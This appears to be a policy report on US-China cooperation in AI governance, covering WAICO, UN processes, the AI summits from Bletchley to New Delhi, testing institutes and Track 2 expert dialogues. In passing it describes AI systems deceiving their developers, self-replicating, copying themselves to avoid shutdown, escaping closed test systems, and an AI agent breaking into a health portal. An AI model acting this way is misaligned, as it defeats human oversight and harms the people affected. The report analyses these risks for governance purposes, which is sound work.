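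Signing made these countries founding members, but an agreement that creates an international organisation usually takes effect only after enough signatories have ratified it. It is unconfirmed whether WAICO's agreement had taken effect by early December 2026. Until it does, the organisation has a founding text, a host city and members, but may lack the legal power to hire staff or collect contributions.

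WAICO is also outside the UN. Its agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, but its members will control it, not the General Assembly. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reported that Guterres attended the signing and called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Beijing can present his attendance as the UN's endorsement. The arrangement suits China, which can praise the UN as the main channel while running a smaller body where it does not need the agreement of 193 states. It could also weaken the UN if governments start taking their requests for training and computing power to Shanghai.

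Joining can bring a developing country training, access to Chinese technology and a part in writing the organisation's early rules. The risk, for any country that depends on American chips or models, is that Washington will see membership as taking sides. The United States launched its own grouping, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI and rare earths. Tanner and colleagues report that many Pax Silica signatories want reassurance that they will keep their access to American frontier models, because the US government held up the release of an Anthropic model.

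But countries do not always have to choose between the American and Chinese groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and signed the WAICO agreement three weeks later. Its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping global AI. Neither Washington nor Beijing has much reason to punish countries for joining both groups as long as both remain loosely organised. Belonging to both would become harder if either group set technical standards that excluded the other side's products.

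Xi has offered AI training to developing countries and named the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as partners, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). A Western government that openly opposed WAICO without offering something similar would also seem to be telling poorer countries to go without such help. European governments may find it easier to stay out of the organisation and say little about it.

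An American president of either party would find it nearly impossible to join WAICO. Members of Congress would object to a body that China founded, houses and would probably dominate, and the objections to UN authority would apply more strongly. WAICO therefore cannot serve as a venue for US-China cooperation in the near future, but it could affect that cooperation indirectly. If it gives Beijing an audience for complaints about American restrictions, Chinese leaders may feel less need to settle them with Washington. Some specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion worried that WAICO and Pax Silica together would deepen the division of AI governance into two camps.

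### Is the UN worth the trouble?

The best argument for the UN is that a leader can accept a rule there without appearing to concede anything to a rival. China and the United States each endorsed the other's resolution in 2024 while arguing bitterly about chips. A UN rule also has a legitimacy that a private deal lacks, because governments that a runaway system might harm have had a say in it. When an American AI agent broke into an Australian health portal, for example, a bilateral channel between Washington and Beijing would have given Australia no right to a warning.

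The usual American objection is sovereignty, which is legally weak because Assembly resolutions do not bind the United States, the Panel makes no recommendations, and Washington can veto Security Council resolutions. Kratsios told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", but that seems a better reason to support a scientific panel than to vote against one. The objection is much stronger politically, because a president whose supporters distrust the UN has little to gain from explaining these legal details to them, especially when he can talk to Xi directly.

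The objection that UN commitments are weak is harder to answer. The 2024 resolutions count as agreements, but there is no sign that any company or government handled a frontier model differently because of them. Stronger commitments would need reporting duties and some way to check compliance, which would make the sovereignty objection more convincing. Bloc politics adds to the problem because China usually negotiates alongside more than a hundred developing countries whose first request is for capacity-building. A text on accidents is therefore likely to cover training and technology transfer as well, and American negotiators would have to explain at home why a safety agreement includes helping China's partners catch up.

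In July the specialists in Tanner and colleagues' discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on something specific, such as responding to incidents that involve freely downloadable models. The usual hope is the reverse, that a multilateral venue will help rivals begin to cooperate. The specialists' view fits what happened in September, when the two governments agreed on a bilateral incident channel while disagreeing at the UN. If the channel works, other countries could later adopt its definitions and procedures through the UN, and a US president could defend them there as American rules that the world had accepted.

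The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027. The Assembly has not yet authorised a third, although the Panel's members serve until February 2029. In more than 500 of the submissions sent before the Geneva meeting, contributors asked for the process to continue. A majority of the Assembly could extend the Dialogue over American objections, as it did when it approved the Panel, but it cannot make the United States send anyone with the authority to negotiate.

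## The AI summits and the networks they produced

The host of an AI summit chooses the guests and the theme and prepares the closing text, so the summit doesn't need the support of a majority of the UN's members. Britain held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India held the next three. The United States and China took part in all four but endorsed the same main text only at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

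| Summit | American representation | US endorsed? | Chinese representation | China endorsed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Vice President Kamala Harris | Yes | Wu Zhaohui, vice-minister of science and technology | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' and ministers' sessions | Yes | Ministers' session only | No |
| Paris, February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance | No | Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing | Yes |
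| New Delhi, February 2026 | Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office | Yes | Chen Jiachang, vice-minister of science and technology | Yes |

The rank of a delegation's leader did not reliably predict whether the government would endorse a summit's text. The United States and China both sent their most senior Trump-era delegations to Paris, where the United States refused to sign.

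### How Bletchley got both signatures

The first declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm," deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models, and expressed particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023).

Both governments could accept this warning because it came with no obligations. The declaration qualifies its promises five times with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", and twice allows for each country's "national circumstances". It sets no limit on any model and avoids the subjects of export controls and military AI, on which Washington and Beijing would probably have disagreed.

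Having a third country as host also helped. Neither Joe Biden nor Xi Jinping had to invite the other or ask for a meeting, and each government accepted British wording rather than its rival's. The long list of signatories also gave both some political cover.

Both governments signed the declaration at Bletchley, but the official talks in Geneva six months later suggested that they did not fear the same things. Two weeks after the summit, Biden and Xi had agreed to hold those talks, but the timing alone does not show that the summit helped. *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant* (Henshall, 2023) noted that questions remained about cooperation between the two countries.

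Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, saw the guest list as an achievement in itself. He told the University of Oxford (2023) that Britain deserved credit for creating "a continuing forum for broad engagement" instead of copying the G7, a group of rich democracies.

### The British quarrel over inviting China

Britain, the host, faced the most visible political difficulties over including China. In September 2023 it confirmed the invitation while accusing Chinese intelligence services of employing a researcher in the British parliament (Heren 2023, *UK invites China to AI safety summit despite parliamentary spying row*).

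Some of the strongest criticism came from Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's own Conservative Party. His predecessor Liz Truss wrote to him that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control", according to *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together*. She reminded him that Britain had decided in 2020 to remove the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) records her argument that Britain should work with its allies. *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023) reports that critics likened the government's policy to "appeasement".

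Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, compared the invitation to "letting the cat in with canaries", Dao Insights reported. Sunak insisted that inviting China was the right thing to do. Elon Musk supported him and said a summit without China would be pointless.

Some of Britain's allies may also have objected to China's attendance. Sumability's *China expected at UK AI summit despite pushback from allies* mentions resistance from Japan, the United States and the European Union, and a British plan to limit China to policy discussions. But it is a one-paragraph news summary that names no official, so it is weak evidence of how strongly the allies objected.

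Sunak's deputy, Oliver Dowden, offered a compromise. He said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions in which "like-minded countries" worked together, according to MR Online. Reports differ on how far Britain carried this out. eNCA reported that Britain had not invited China to the more sensitive discussions on the second day, when Harris and other leaders met. Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* says Wu joined the leaders, although Britain did not acknowledge it. The eNCA report appeared before the second day was over, so Kontan's may be the better account.

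If Wu was in the room, Britain had found a way to talk to China without the other leaders having to be photographed with him. Two presidents could hardly do this at their own summit. But it also meant that Beijing, which normally insists on equal treatment, accepted being kept out of public view. Sunak also lost some credit for including China, since a journalist asked him at the closing news conference why he had excluded it.

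Sunak's critics did not get the invitation withdrawn, and the quarrel did him little apparent harm. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged that he could be satisfied with the event and with television coverage that featured driverless cars and possible cures for cancer.

### More detail in Seoul, without China

South Korea and Britain co-chaired the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, a week after American and Chinese officials had met in Geneva. China stayed out of the leaders' session, which took place by video, but attended the ministers' day. The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts from both days. Ten countries and the European Union agreed to the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the European Union agreed to the ministers' statement. Both lists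 include the United States but not China.

The leaders promised to "protect and promote democratic values", which would have been awkward for Beijing to sign. The ministers' statement has no such phrase, and it is more specific about dangerous models than the Bletchley Declaration. It describes severe risks from models that could help terrorists or other non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and from models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. The ministers also recognised that governments have a role in promoting outside tests of models developed on their territory. They planned to propose thresholds for severe risk in time for the next summit.

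None of this was binding, but China may not have signed because it has several leading AI developers and so had more reason than most countries to worry that outside tests might become a requirement. Of the countries at Bletchley, only Brazil, China and Ireland are missing from the ministers' list. Since more than twenty of the same governments accepted a more detailed text six months after Bletchley, China probably signed the earlier one only because it committed signatories to so little.

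The separate safety pledges by companies, which China's Zhipu AI joined, had some effect. Many of the signatories later published the safety frameworks they had promised, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. Inviting companies can therefore bring in a Chinese developer even when its government refuses to sign, although the company cannot commit Beijing to anything.

### Why Washington refused the Paris text

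The United States and China reversed positions at the Paris summit in February 2025. China signed the main statement, along with about 60 other governments and regional bodies. The United States, where Donald Trump had taken office three weeks earlier, refused to sign it.

The draft promised to make AI "sustainable for people and the planet" and mentioned gender equality and linguistic diversity, according to the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). It also reaffirmed support for the new UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI, which Washington later openly opposed. A newspaper report reproduced by Storyfa says that American negotiators tried to remove the language about inclusiveness, sustainability and international frameworks. CSIS reports that they also objected to the emphasis on multilateralism.

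Washington declined to explain officially why it refused to sign the Paris declaration, according to the Law Gazette, so Vance's speech is the best public evidence of its reasons. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (GZERO Media, 2025). He argued that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that American AI must remain free of ideological bias (Hallam, 2025). He also warned other countries that buying cheap technology from authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

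China's signature was therefore probably not the main obstacle. On his first day in office, Trump had ordered the country out of the Paris climate agreement and ended federal diversity programmes. If he had then endorsed a statement on sustainability and inclusion, his supporters could have accused him of bringing back policies he had just abolished. Pointing to the many other signatories would not have helped him, because his supporters disliked the wording itself.

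Britain also refused to sign, but for nearly the opposite reason. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that Britain wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. If the French hosts had satisfied Britain, the text would have been even harder for Washington to accept.

The refusal let China appear more cooperative than the United States while conceding almost nothing. Zhang Guoqing offered to work with other countries on security and to share China's AI achievements, according to RTHK (2025). Three days after the summit, China Daily (2025) cited analysts who said that America's absence from the statement made Xi's plan for governing AI more relevant.

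### What changed in New Delhi

A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, and the number of endorsers grew from 88 to 91 over the following weeks (Fortune, 2026; Vikaspedia, *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). The American position had hardly changed. Kratsios again rejected global governance of AI and complained of a "general atmosphere of fear" at international forums (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He told other governments that putting their own people first did not mean joining international efforts that were "purely symbolic" or that sacrificed national self-determination.

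The text had changed much more. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), as published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, does not mention the UN, gender equality or climate change. It includes a promise to respect national sovereignty and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. It does not use the words "safety" or "risk", though one short section calls for secure and trustworthy AI. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reported that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

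In Putnam's terms, India found a text inside both governments' win-sets by leaving out almost everything that either might have had to defend at home. The United States and China therefore agreed to a declaration that hardly addresses frontier AI risk. It contains less on that subject than the text they had both signed at Bletchley, even though the models had become far more capable in the meantime.

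Washington also had commercial reasons to please India, its host, rather than quarrel over the wording of a voluntary declaration. According to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), Kratsios brought senior officials from the State and Commerce Departments. He announced loans and other help for countries that buy American AI systems, and a program to send technical volunteers to developing countries.

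China's attendance at the New Delhi summit depended partly on its relations with India. An Indian diplomat linked the decision to the improvement in relations since Prime Minister Narendra Modi visited China in August 2025, according to NDTV. A summit with a rotating host can therefore lose China or the United States over a dispute that does not involve the other. At the summit, Chen Jiachang promoted Xi's AI initiative and support for developing countries.

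Frontier risk did come up at an official side event on frontier AI safety, which the Brookings Institution helped to organise. A Chinese researcher attended, according to Tsinghua University's I-AIIG's *I-AIIG Attends AI Impact Summit 2026 Working Group Meetings* (2026). A Tsinghua professor also took part in several rounds of consultations on the declaration. But such meetings can take place at any large conference, whether or not leaders sign anything.

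### How the hosts changed the subject

Each host had to show its own public that the summit had been worth holding. Sunak used safety to make that case. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) spoke of seizing the technology's opportunities while giving people "peace of mind" that governments would keep them safe. Britain could also claim leadership in a field where it had expertise but few companies to rival America's. It limited the meeting to about 100 people from 30 countries, mostly countries with more advanced AI industries.

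South Korea made safety, innovation and inclusion equal themes of its summit. France then invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries and announced €109 billion of investment. President Emmanuel Macron promoted French nuclear power for data centres with the slogan "plug baby, plug". India, the first host from the developing world, wanted to be a counterweight to the United States and China, according to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026). Fortune described India's summit as stronger on investment than on binding commitments.

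A host can advertise investment, such as a new data centre, more easily than safety, because nobody sees the accidents that safety work prevents. The larger guest lists also shifted attention away from safety, because most of the added governments, as at the UN, cared more about access to AI than about losing control of it. The Seoul ministers had asked for proposals on thresholds for severe risk before Paris, but the draft Paris statement mentions none.

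Supporters of the newer summits can reasonably argue that a forum limited to catastrophic risk would have left out most of the world, and that countries without frontier companies deserve a say in what AI is used for. Kratsios went further, saying that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and excludes developing countries. A broader agenda makes it easier for the United States and China to attend, but it gives them less reason to discuss the risks that only they can reduce.

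The summits have at least continued, although some European officials told CSIS after Paris that they were considering asking for an end to them. India held its own a year later, and Switzerland plans to host the next in Geneva in 2027. Switzerland is neutral and has no leading AI company, so it could suit both Washington and Beijing. If it wants to return to catastrophic risk, though, it will need a text that a US administration hostile to the word "safety" can defend at home. It might do better to ask for one practical result, such as a common definition of an AI incident, than for another general declaration.

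### The REAIM summits on military AI

The AI summits deal only with civilian uses, according to a footnote to the Paris statement published in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series for military uses, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which met in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

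The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 call to action, but only the United States endorsed the 2024 blueprint. Neither endorsed the text at the summit in Spain, where 35 of the 85 countries present did. At The Hague, the United States also launched its own declaration on military AI, which many of its allies joined but China did not.

A government endorses a call to action by allowing the organisers to add its name to a list. Like other political statements, the call creates no legal duty, and nobody inspects the state's weapons or asks for a report. The 2023 call encouraged states to write their own national strategies and principles for military AI, so each could decide for itself what responsible use required. Natorski quotes its prediction that AI "will drastically impact the future of military operations", but accepting this doesn't require a military to change what it does.

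An endorsement can still have some effect. Other governments can quote the text when a state seems to depart from it, and officials who already want stricter rules can use it in arguments with their own armed forces. Voters could in principle punish a leader for breaking the promise, but few have heard of REAIM, and it is hard to prove a breach of a promise to act "responsibly". If a navy fielded a boat that chose its own targets, it could claim that a commander's approval of the mission counted as human oversight.

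The US and Chinese governments seem more willing to accept public texts that do not cover their armed forces. In February 2026 they refused the military declaration in Spain, then endorsed the civilian one in New Delhi about two weeks later. The pattern was the same in Paris, on a smaller scale. *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation* reports that only 26 countries supported a statement there on human oversight in war, and that the United States was not among them.

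Neither the United States nor China wants to accept limits that the other might ignore, and a conference that cannot check compliance does not remove that worry. The unwritten understanding on military AI that American officials reported from Shenzhen in November 2026 could not remove it either.

### A network of testing institutes

The summits' most practical product was a group of government bodies that test AI models. Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute around the time of Bletchley to test models and study their risks, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. The United States soon announced its own. In Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to build a network of such bodies. They proposed that the bodies share information about what models can do, develop tests together and monitor "AI harms and safety incidents".

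The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Before the meeting, American, British and Singaporean testers had tried out common methods on a Meta model. They wanted to learn why two laboratories testing the same model might get different results, because countries need to understand such differences before they can rely on each other's tests.

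The network's name then became a problem under the new Trump administration, which, Siddiqui and colleagues observe, avoided the word "safety". Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and in June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

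The new name describes technical work that the Trump administration could support without appearing to back the safety policies it had criticised. The American centre's mission also changed, and now emphasises national security, American competitiveness in AI and the risks of foreign systems. These aims are compatible with testing for dangerous abilities, but they give the centre less reason to share what it learns with China.

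China has never belonged to the network. At the time of the Paris summit it presented its own counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which links existing universities, laboratories and research institutes. CSIS notes that the association works somewhat differently from the American and British institutes. It gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it is not a single government office with its own testing staff. If an American official sent it an urgent warning about a model, the association would probably have to find a ministry willing to act.

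The American centre and Chinese government testers are not known to have run a joint test, but the American centre can test many of the best Chinese models on its own because anyone can download them. In 2025 it tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and published a report that criticised their security and their repetition of Chinese government positions. Such tests can uncover real dangers, but the results also help promote American products, so Chinese developers are unlikely to treat them as neutral advice.

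### What leaving China out saved and lost

The network probably drew less criticism in the United States because China was not a member. Its members planned to share information about models' abilities and weaknesses, which is what hawks in Congress least want Beijing to have. If China had joined, the other institutes might have withheld their most useful findings, or the American institute might have had to defend its funding.

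The political benefit of leaving China out of the testing network is easy to exaggerate. The United States had already signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China, and the loudest complaints were about the British host. A testing network might give away secrets, which a declaration does not. But excluding China did not protect the American institute from its main political difficulty after 2024, the new administration's dislike of AI safety as a cause.

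The loss was mainly in shared methods. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory each run 100 tests to see whether an AI agent will escape from a closed computer system. The American agent escapes 10 times and the Chinese one 30 times. The Chinese agent might be more dangerous, or the American laboratory might have counted only escapes to the open internet while the Chinese one counted every attempt to open a forbidden file. If both had used the same definition and test system, they could compare the numbers without either handing over its model.

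By November 2026 American officials wanted to exchange testing practices with China directly, and the two governments still had to define an AI incident. The network's members had agreed in 2024 to work on both subjects. If China had been a member, officials on both sides would at least have had two years to learn how the other's testers worked. Membership would not have guaranteed progress, because Beijing might have sent diplomats instead of engineers or used the meetings to complain about chip controls.

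The institutes could work with China without making it a full member. At Bletchley, Britain had admitted China to some sessions and kept others for its allies. The institutes could likewise invite Chinese testers to discuss how to measure an AI agent's escape from a closed system, while keeping tests that involve biological weapons or unpatched software flaws among themselves. Singapore, a member on good terms with both the United States and China, would be a natural place to try this. The members could also publish their methods for anyone to use. This would not require meeting with China, but the United States would still have to take China's word that Chinese laboratories had run the tests.

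## Unofficial dialogues between experts

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for more than four years when their governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. By then the experts had war-gamed accidents with AI weapons and begun work on a shared glossary.

### Who meets, who pays and who hears about it

Most participants in Track 2 dialogues are academics, think-tank researchers, and retired officials or military officers. Track 1.5 meetings also include serving officials, usually in a personal capacity. These officials can take ideas into government more directly, but their presence makes it harder for their government to deny involvement in the talks.

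Some meetings are hard to classify as official or unofficial. In May 2026, Singapore organised a scientific exchange on AI safety. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus* (2026) lists researchers from Fudan University and the Chinese company Huawei alongside a member of Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body.

In unofficial dialogues, an institution on each side usually chooses its own team, and private foundations pay. Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* lists the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation as the dialogue's funders. The two teams meet in neutral countries so that neither has to host the other.

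Many Track 2 meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. This lets people try out an idea and drop it later. Chris Meserole, who helped found the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, recalled in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025) that the teams published nothing about it for a few years. The Chinese team's published list of members ends with a few "who prefer not to be identified". Because such talks are private, nearly everything outsiders know about them comes from participants.

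Ideas reach officials mainly through personal contacts. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another dialogue series, on military AI, which met in Thailand the same week as the official talks in Geneva. The American team discussed its plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and was due to see them again afterwards. Participants can also brief old colleagues "over a beer", as one former official put it. The Americans expected Chinese intelligence to collect information on them, and a former senior official welcomed this because their message would reach Beijing faster in an intelligence report.

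### The scientists' red lines

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior computer scientists from China, North America and Europe. Yoshua Bengio convened the first meeting with Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) announced the results the day before the Bletchley summit opened. The Safe AI Forum, an American organisation, now runs the series with local partners. Each meeting has produced a public statement.

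| Meeting | Main concern | Main proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled frontier AI | A third of developers' AI research spending for safety; immediate shutdown of systems that cross red lines |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic risks | Five red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safety as a "global public good" | Emergency agreements between countries; safety guarantees from developers; research on verification |
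| Shanghai, July 2025 | AI that deceives its developers | Tests before and after release; verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse by non-state groups | Legally agreed thresholds for testing and delaying models; shared threat information; mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders |

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents the Beijing red lines as a way for countries to coordinate. Under these rules, no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, or "unduly increase its power and influence". AI systems also should not carry out cyberattacks, deceive their creators or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction.

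Some of the rules would be easier to apply than others. An AI agent that copies itself to a second server to avoid a shutdown has clearly broken the first rule. If it opens extra computing accounts to finish a job faster, inspectors could reasonably disagree about whether it has "unduly" increased its power. The scientists saw part of this problem, since in Venice they asked for research on verification and in Shanghai they asked for red lines that outsiders could check.

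The signatories include people who build AI. The head of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Wei Kai, who directs an institute at a Chinese government research academy, signed the Shanghai statement. But they signed as individuals, and no leading developer is known to have promised a third of its research spending to safety.

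In London the scientists focused on criminals and terrorists. They warned that non-state groups with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, according to the full text published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research. Washington and Beijing can discuss this danger more easily because neither has to admit that its own laboratories are the problem. Some of the remedies would still be contentious, because the scientists considered delays especially important for freely downloadable models, which nobody can recall after release, and Chinese companies publish many of the best ones.

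The organisers say the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials in Beijing and again in Shanghai. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm". Their presence was a sign of tacit endorsement, according to a news report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*. IDAIS describes no equivalent meeting with senior American officials, so the scientists may have had better access to Beijing than to Washington.

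Enthusiasm at a meeting is weak evidence of influence. Wasil and Durgin quote a 2024 Chinese technical standard under which companies should be cautious with AI that can deceive humans or replicate itself. This guidance resembles the red lines, but the standard dates from around the time of the Beijing meeting, so the similarity may only mean that Chinese regulators and scientists were already reading the same research.

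### Memos, definitions and war games

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue deals mainly with military AI. It began after Brookings approached Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired CISS, at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019. She later signed three of the IDAIS statements, so the two networks overlap. The teams had held 14 rounds by June 2026 (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, 2026).

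In the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the most useful work the teams did. If American officers believe that their Chinese counterparts do not understand the technology's dangers, they may expect China to deploy unsafe weapons quickly and feel pressure to do the same. A competent Chinese memo on those dangers weakens that argument for rushing.

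The teams then worked on definitions. By April 2024 the Chinese side had proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they had agreed on joint interpretations of 25, according to Tsinghua CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024). In the glossary, first published in August 2024, they set out each side's official usage so that readers can see where it differs, and did not try to merge the two countries' definitions. Xiao Qian, who helps lead the Chinese team, said they were encouraged by the five major nuclear powers, which published a joint nuclear glossary in 2022 after ten years of difficult discussions.

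A glossary can prevent confusion. Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who attended the talks in Thailand, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been talking past each other because they understood "lethal autonomous weapons" differently. If negotiators promised to keep such weapons under human control without noticing the difference, each government could believe it had kept the promise while the other believed it had not.

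Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed many of the war games for the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, wrote scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country. At some meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team and tried to stop a mistake by an AI system from escalating a conventional war. The two sides also took turns choosing the scenarios, and their choices showed what each feared most.

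The group in Thailand used a similar method. In one of its exercises, an algorithm error caused an invented country's weapon to kill another country's pilot. Participants concluded that nobody would believe this explanation unless the country responsible had already done extensive work on safety and transparency. They then drafted guidelines for testing weapons and investigating accidents. The former senior official said the exercise had persuaded Chinese participants to go beyond general principles, although this is an American's account of what the Chinese learned.

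The experts did not always agree. When the same group discussed acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level" and asked whether the harm was "one dead American", perhaps as a joke. In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the teams differed over artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most tasks). Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, doubted that current methods would lead to it, and Xiao said that Chinese scientists themselves disagreed. Such doubts may help explain why Chinese officials in Geneva treated runaway AI as almost theoretical.

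### Did the experts produce the nuclear statement?

Participants have claimed considerable influence. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who led the American team, said in January 2025 that human control of nuclear launches was one area of agreement from the dialogue, and that he was proud Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had endorsed it. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, went further, attributing this progress to the glossary.

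The dates make some influence possible. In April 2024, seven months before the leaders met in Lima, Brookings reported that both teams believed humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl and others on the American team also had the contacts to pass this view on to serving officials. But no published memo, draft or official testimony shows that the wording went from the experts to the presidents.

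The idea was also circulating outside the dialogue. Days before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that Biden and Xi were about to pledge a ban on AI in controlling nuclear warheads, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023). No such pledge followed, but the report shows that people were already discussing the subject in connection with the summit. By Lima, American officials had also reportedly spent months trying to overcome Beijing's resistance. The dialogue may have helped them judge what Beijing could accept, but it is impossible to say whether the leaders would have made the statement without it.

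An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks claimed that AI would probably not have been on the list of results from Woodside without Track 2 dialogues, because officials needed help becoming comfortable with such a complicated subject. That is plausible, but the participant had an interest in believing it. The meetings with Pentagon officials are better evidence that the experts had access to government, though they do not show that anyone there changed a policy.

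The official talks in Geneva suggest that unofficial dialogues often fail to shape what governments discuss. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already held nine rounds of dialogue, and in April Brookings had suggested topics for the governments, including AI-assisted attacks on hospitals and water plants. The governments still came without a shared agenda, and in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre, called the talks "shambolic".

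China Focus's explanation is that the experts in Washington who meet Chinese counterparts mostly work in separate circles from those who brief Congress on AI strategy, and that no procedure passes the glossary's definitions to the American agency that sets technical standards. It adds that Chinese experts often work closer to the state, which gives them more influence at home but leaves Americans unsure whether they are hearing a researcher's opinion or an official position.

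The experts' advice in 2026 was at least close to what the governments did next. About two weeks before Donald Trump's May visit to Beijing, three Americans travelled to China to discuss the loss of control over AI (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). In May, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents, and the governments announced an incident channel in September. But many other people had made similar proposals, so the resemblance is little evidence of who influenced whom.

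### Talks without a political sponsor

China Focus argues that research cooperation continues even when relations are bad because it needs no diplomatic agreement or government budget. Climate cooperation between the two countries depended on senior politicians and shrank when Trump withdrew support in his first term, but foundations and universities can keep paying for meetings on AI whoever is president. In March 2026, for example, researchers from the Safe AI Forum compared the two countries' AI rules with Chinese scholars at Fudan University.

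But participants still need permission to attend. Either government can refuse a visa, which is a good reason to meet outside both countries, in places such as Munich or Thailand. Even then, Chinese academics generally need their employer's approval to travel abroad, and serving officers and researchers at state institutes are likely to face tighter limits on where they go and what they say. Beijing can therefore end a dialogue without an announcement by keeping its experts at home.

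American participants face different obstacles. A scientist whose laboratory depends on federal money has to consider restrictions such as the Wolf Amendment and possible questions from Congress. Telling a Chinese colleague about controlled technology can count as an export and may require a licence, even if both people are in California. Published research is generally exempt. Definitions and hypothetical scenarios are therefore safer subjects than an unpatched flaw in a real model, although discussing the flaw may do more to prevent an accident.

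Private funding also makes dialogues dependent on their donors. Kahl said the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue would not be possible without Minderoo's support. A foundation may be more patient than a politician, but it can also lose interest. An organiser with one main donor may then have trouble finding another, because the results of a dialogue are hard to show.

Xiao said that the teams had kept working because they thought the subject too important to drop, but that new sanctions had made meetings harder and tension had limited their progress. Both governments have to tolerate the dialogue for it to continue, though no president has to promote it. The Chinese team probably depends on that tolerance more than the American team does.

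### When an idea becomes policy

David Edelman, a member of the American team, told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" about what unofficial talks produce. Officials lose that deniability when they adopt a proposal, because they then have to defend it as their own.

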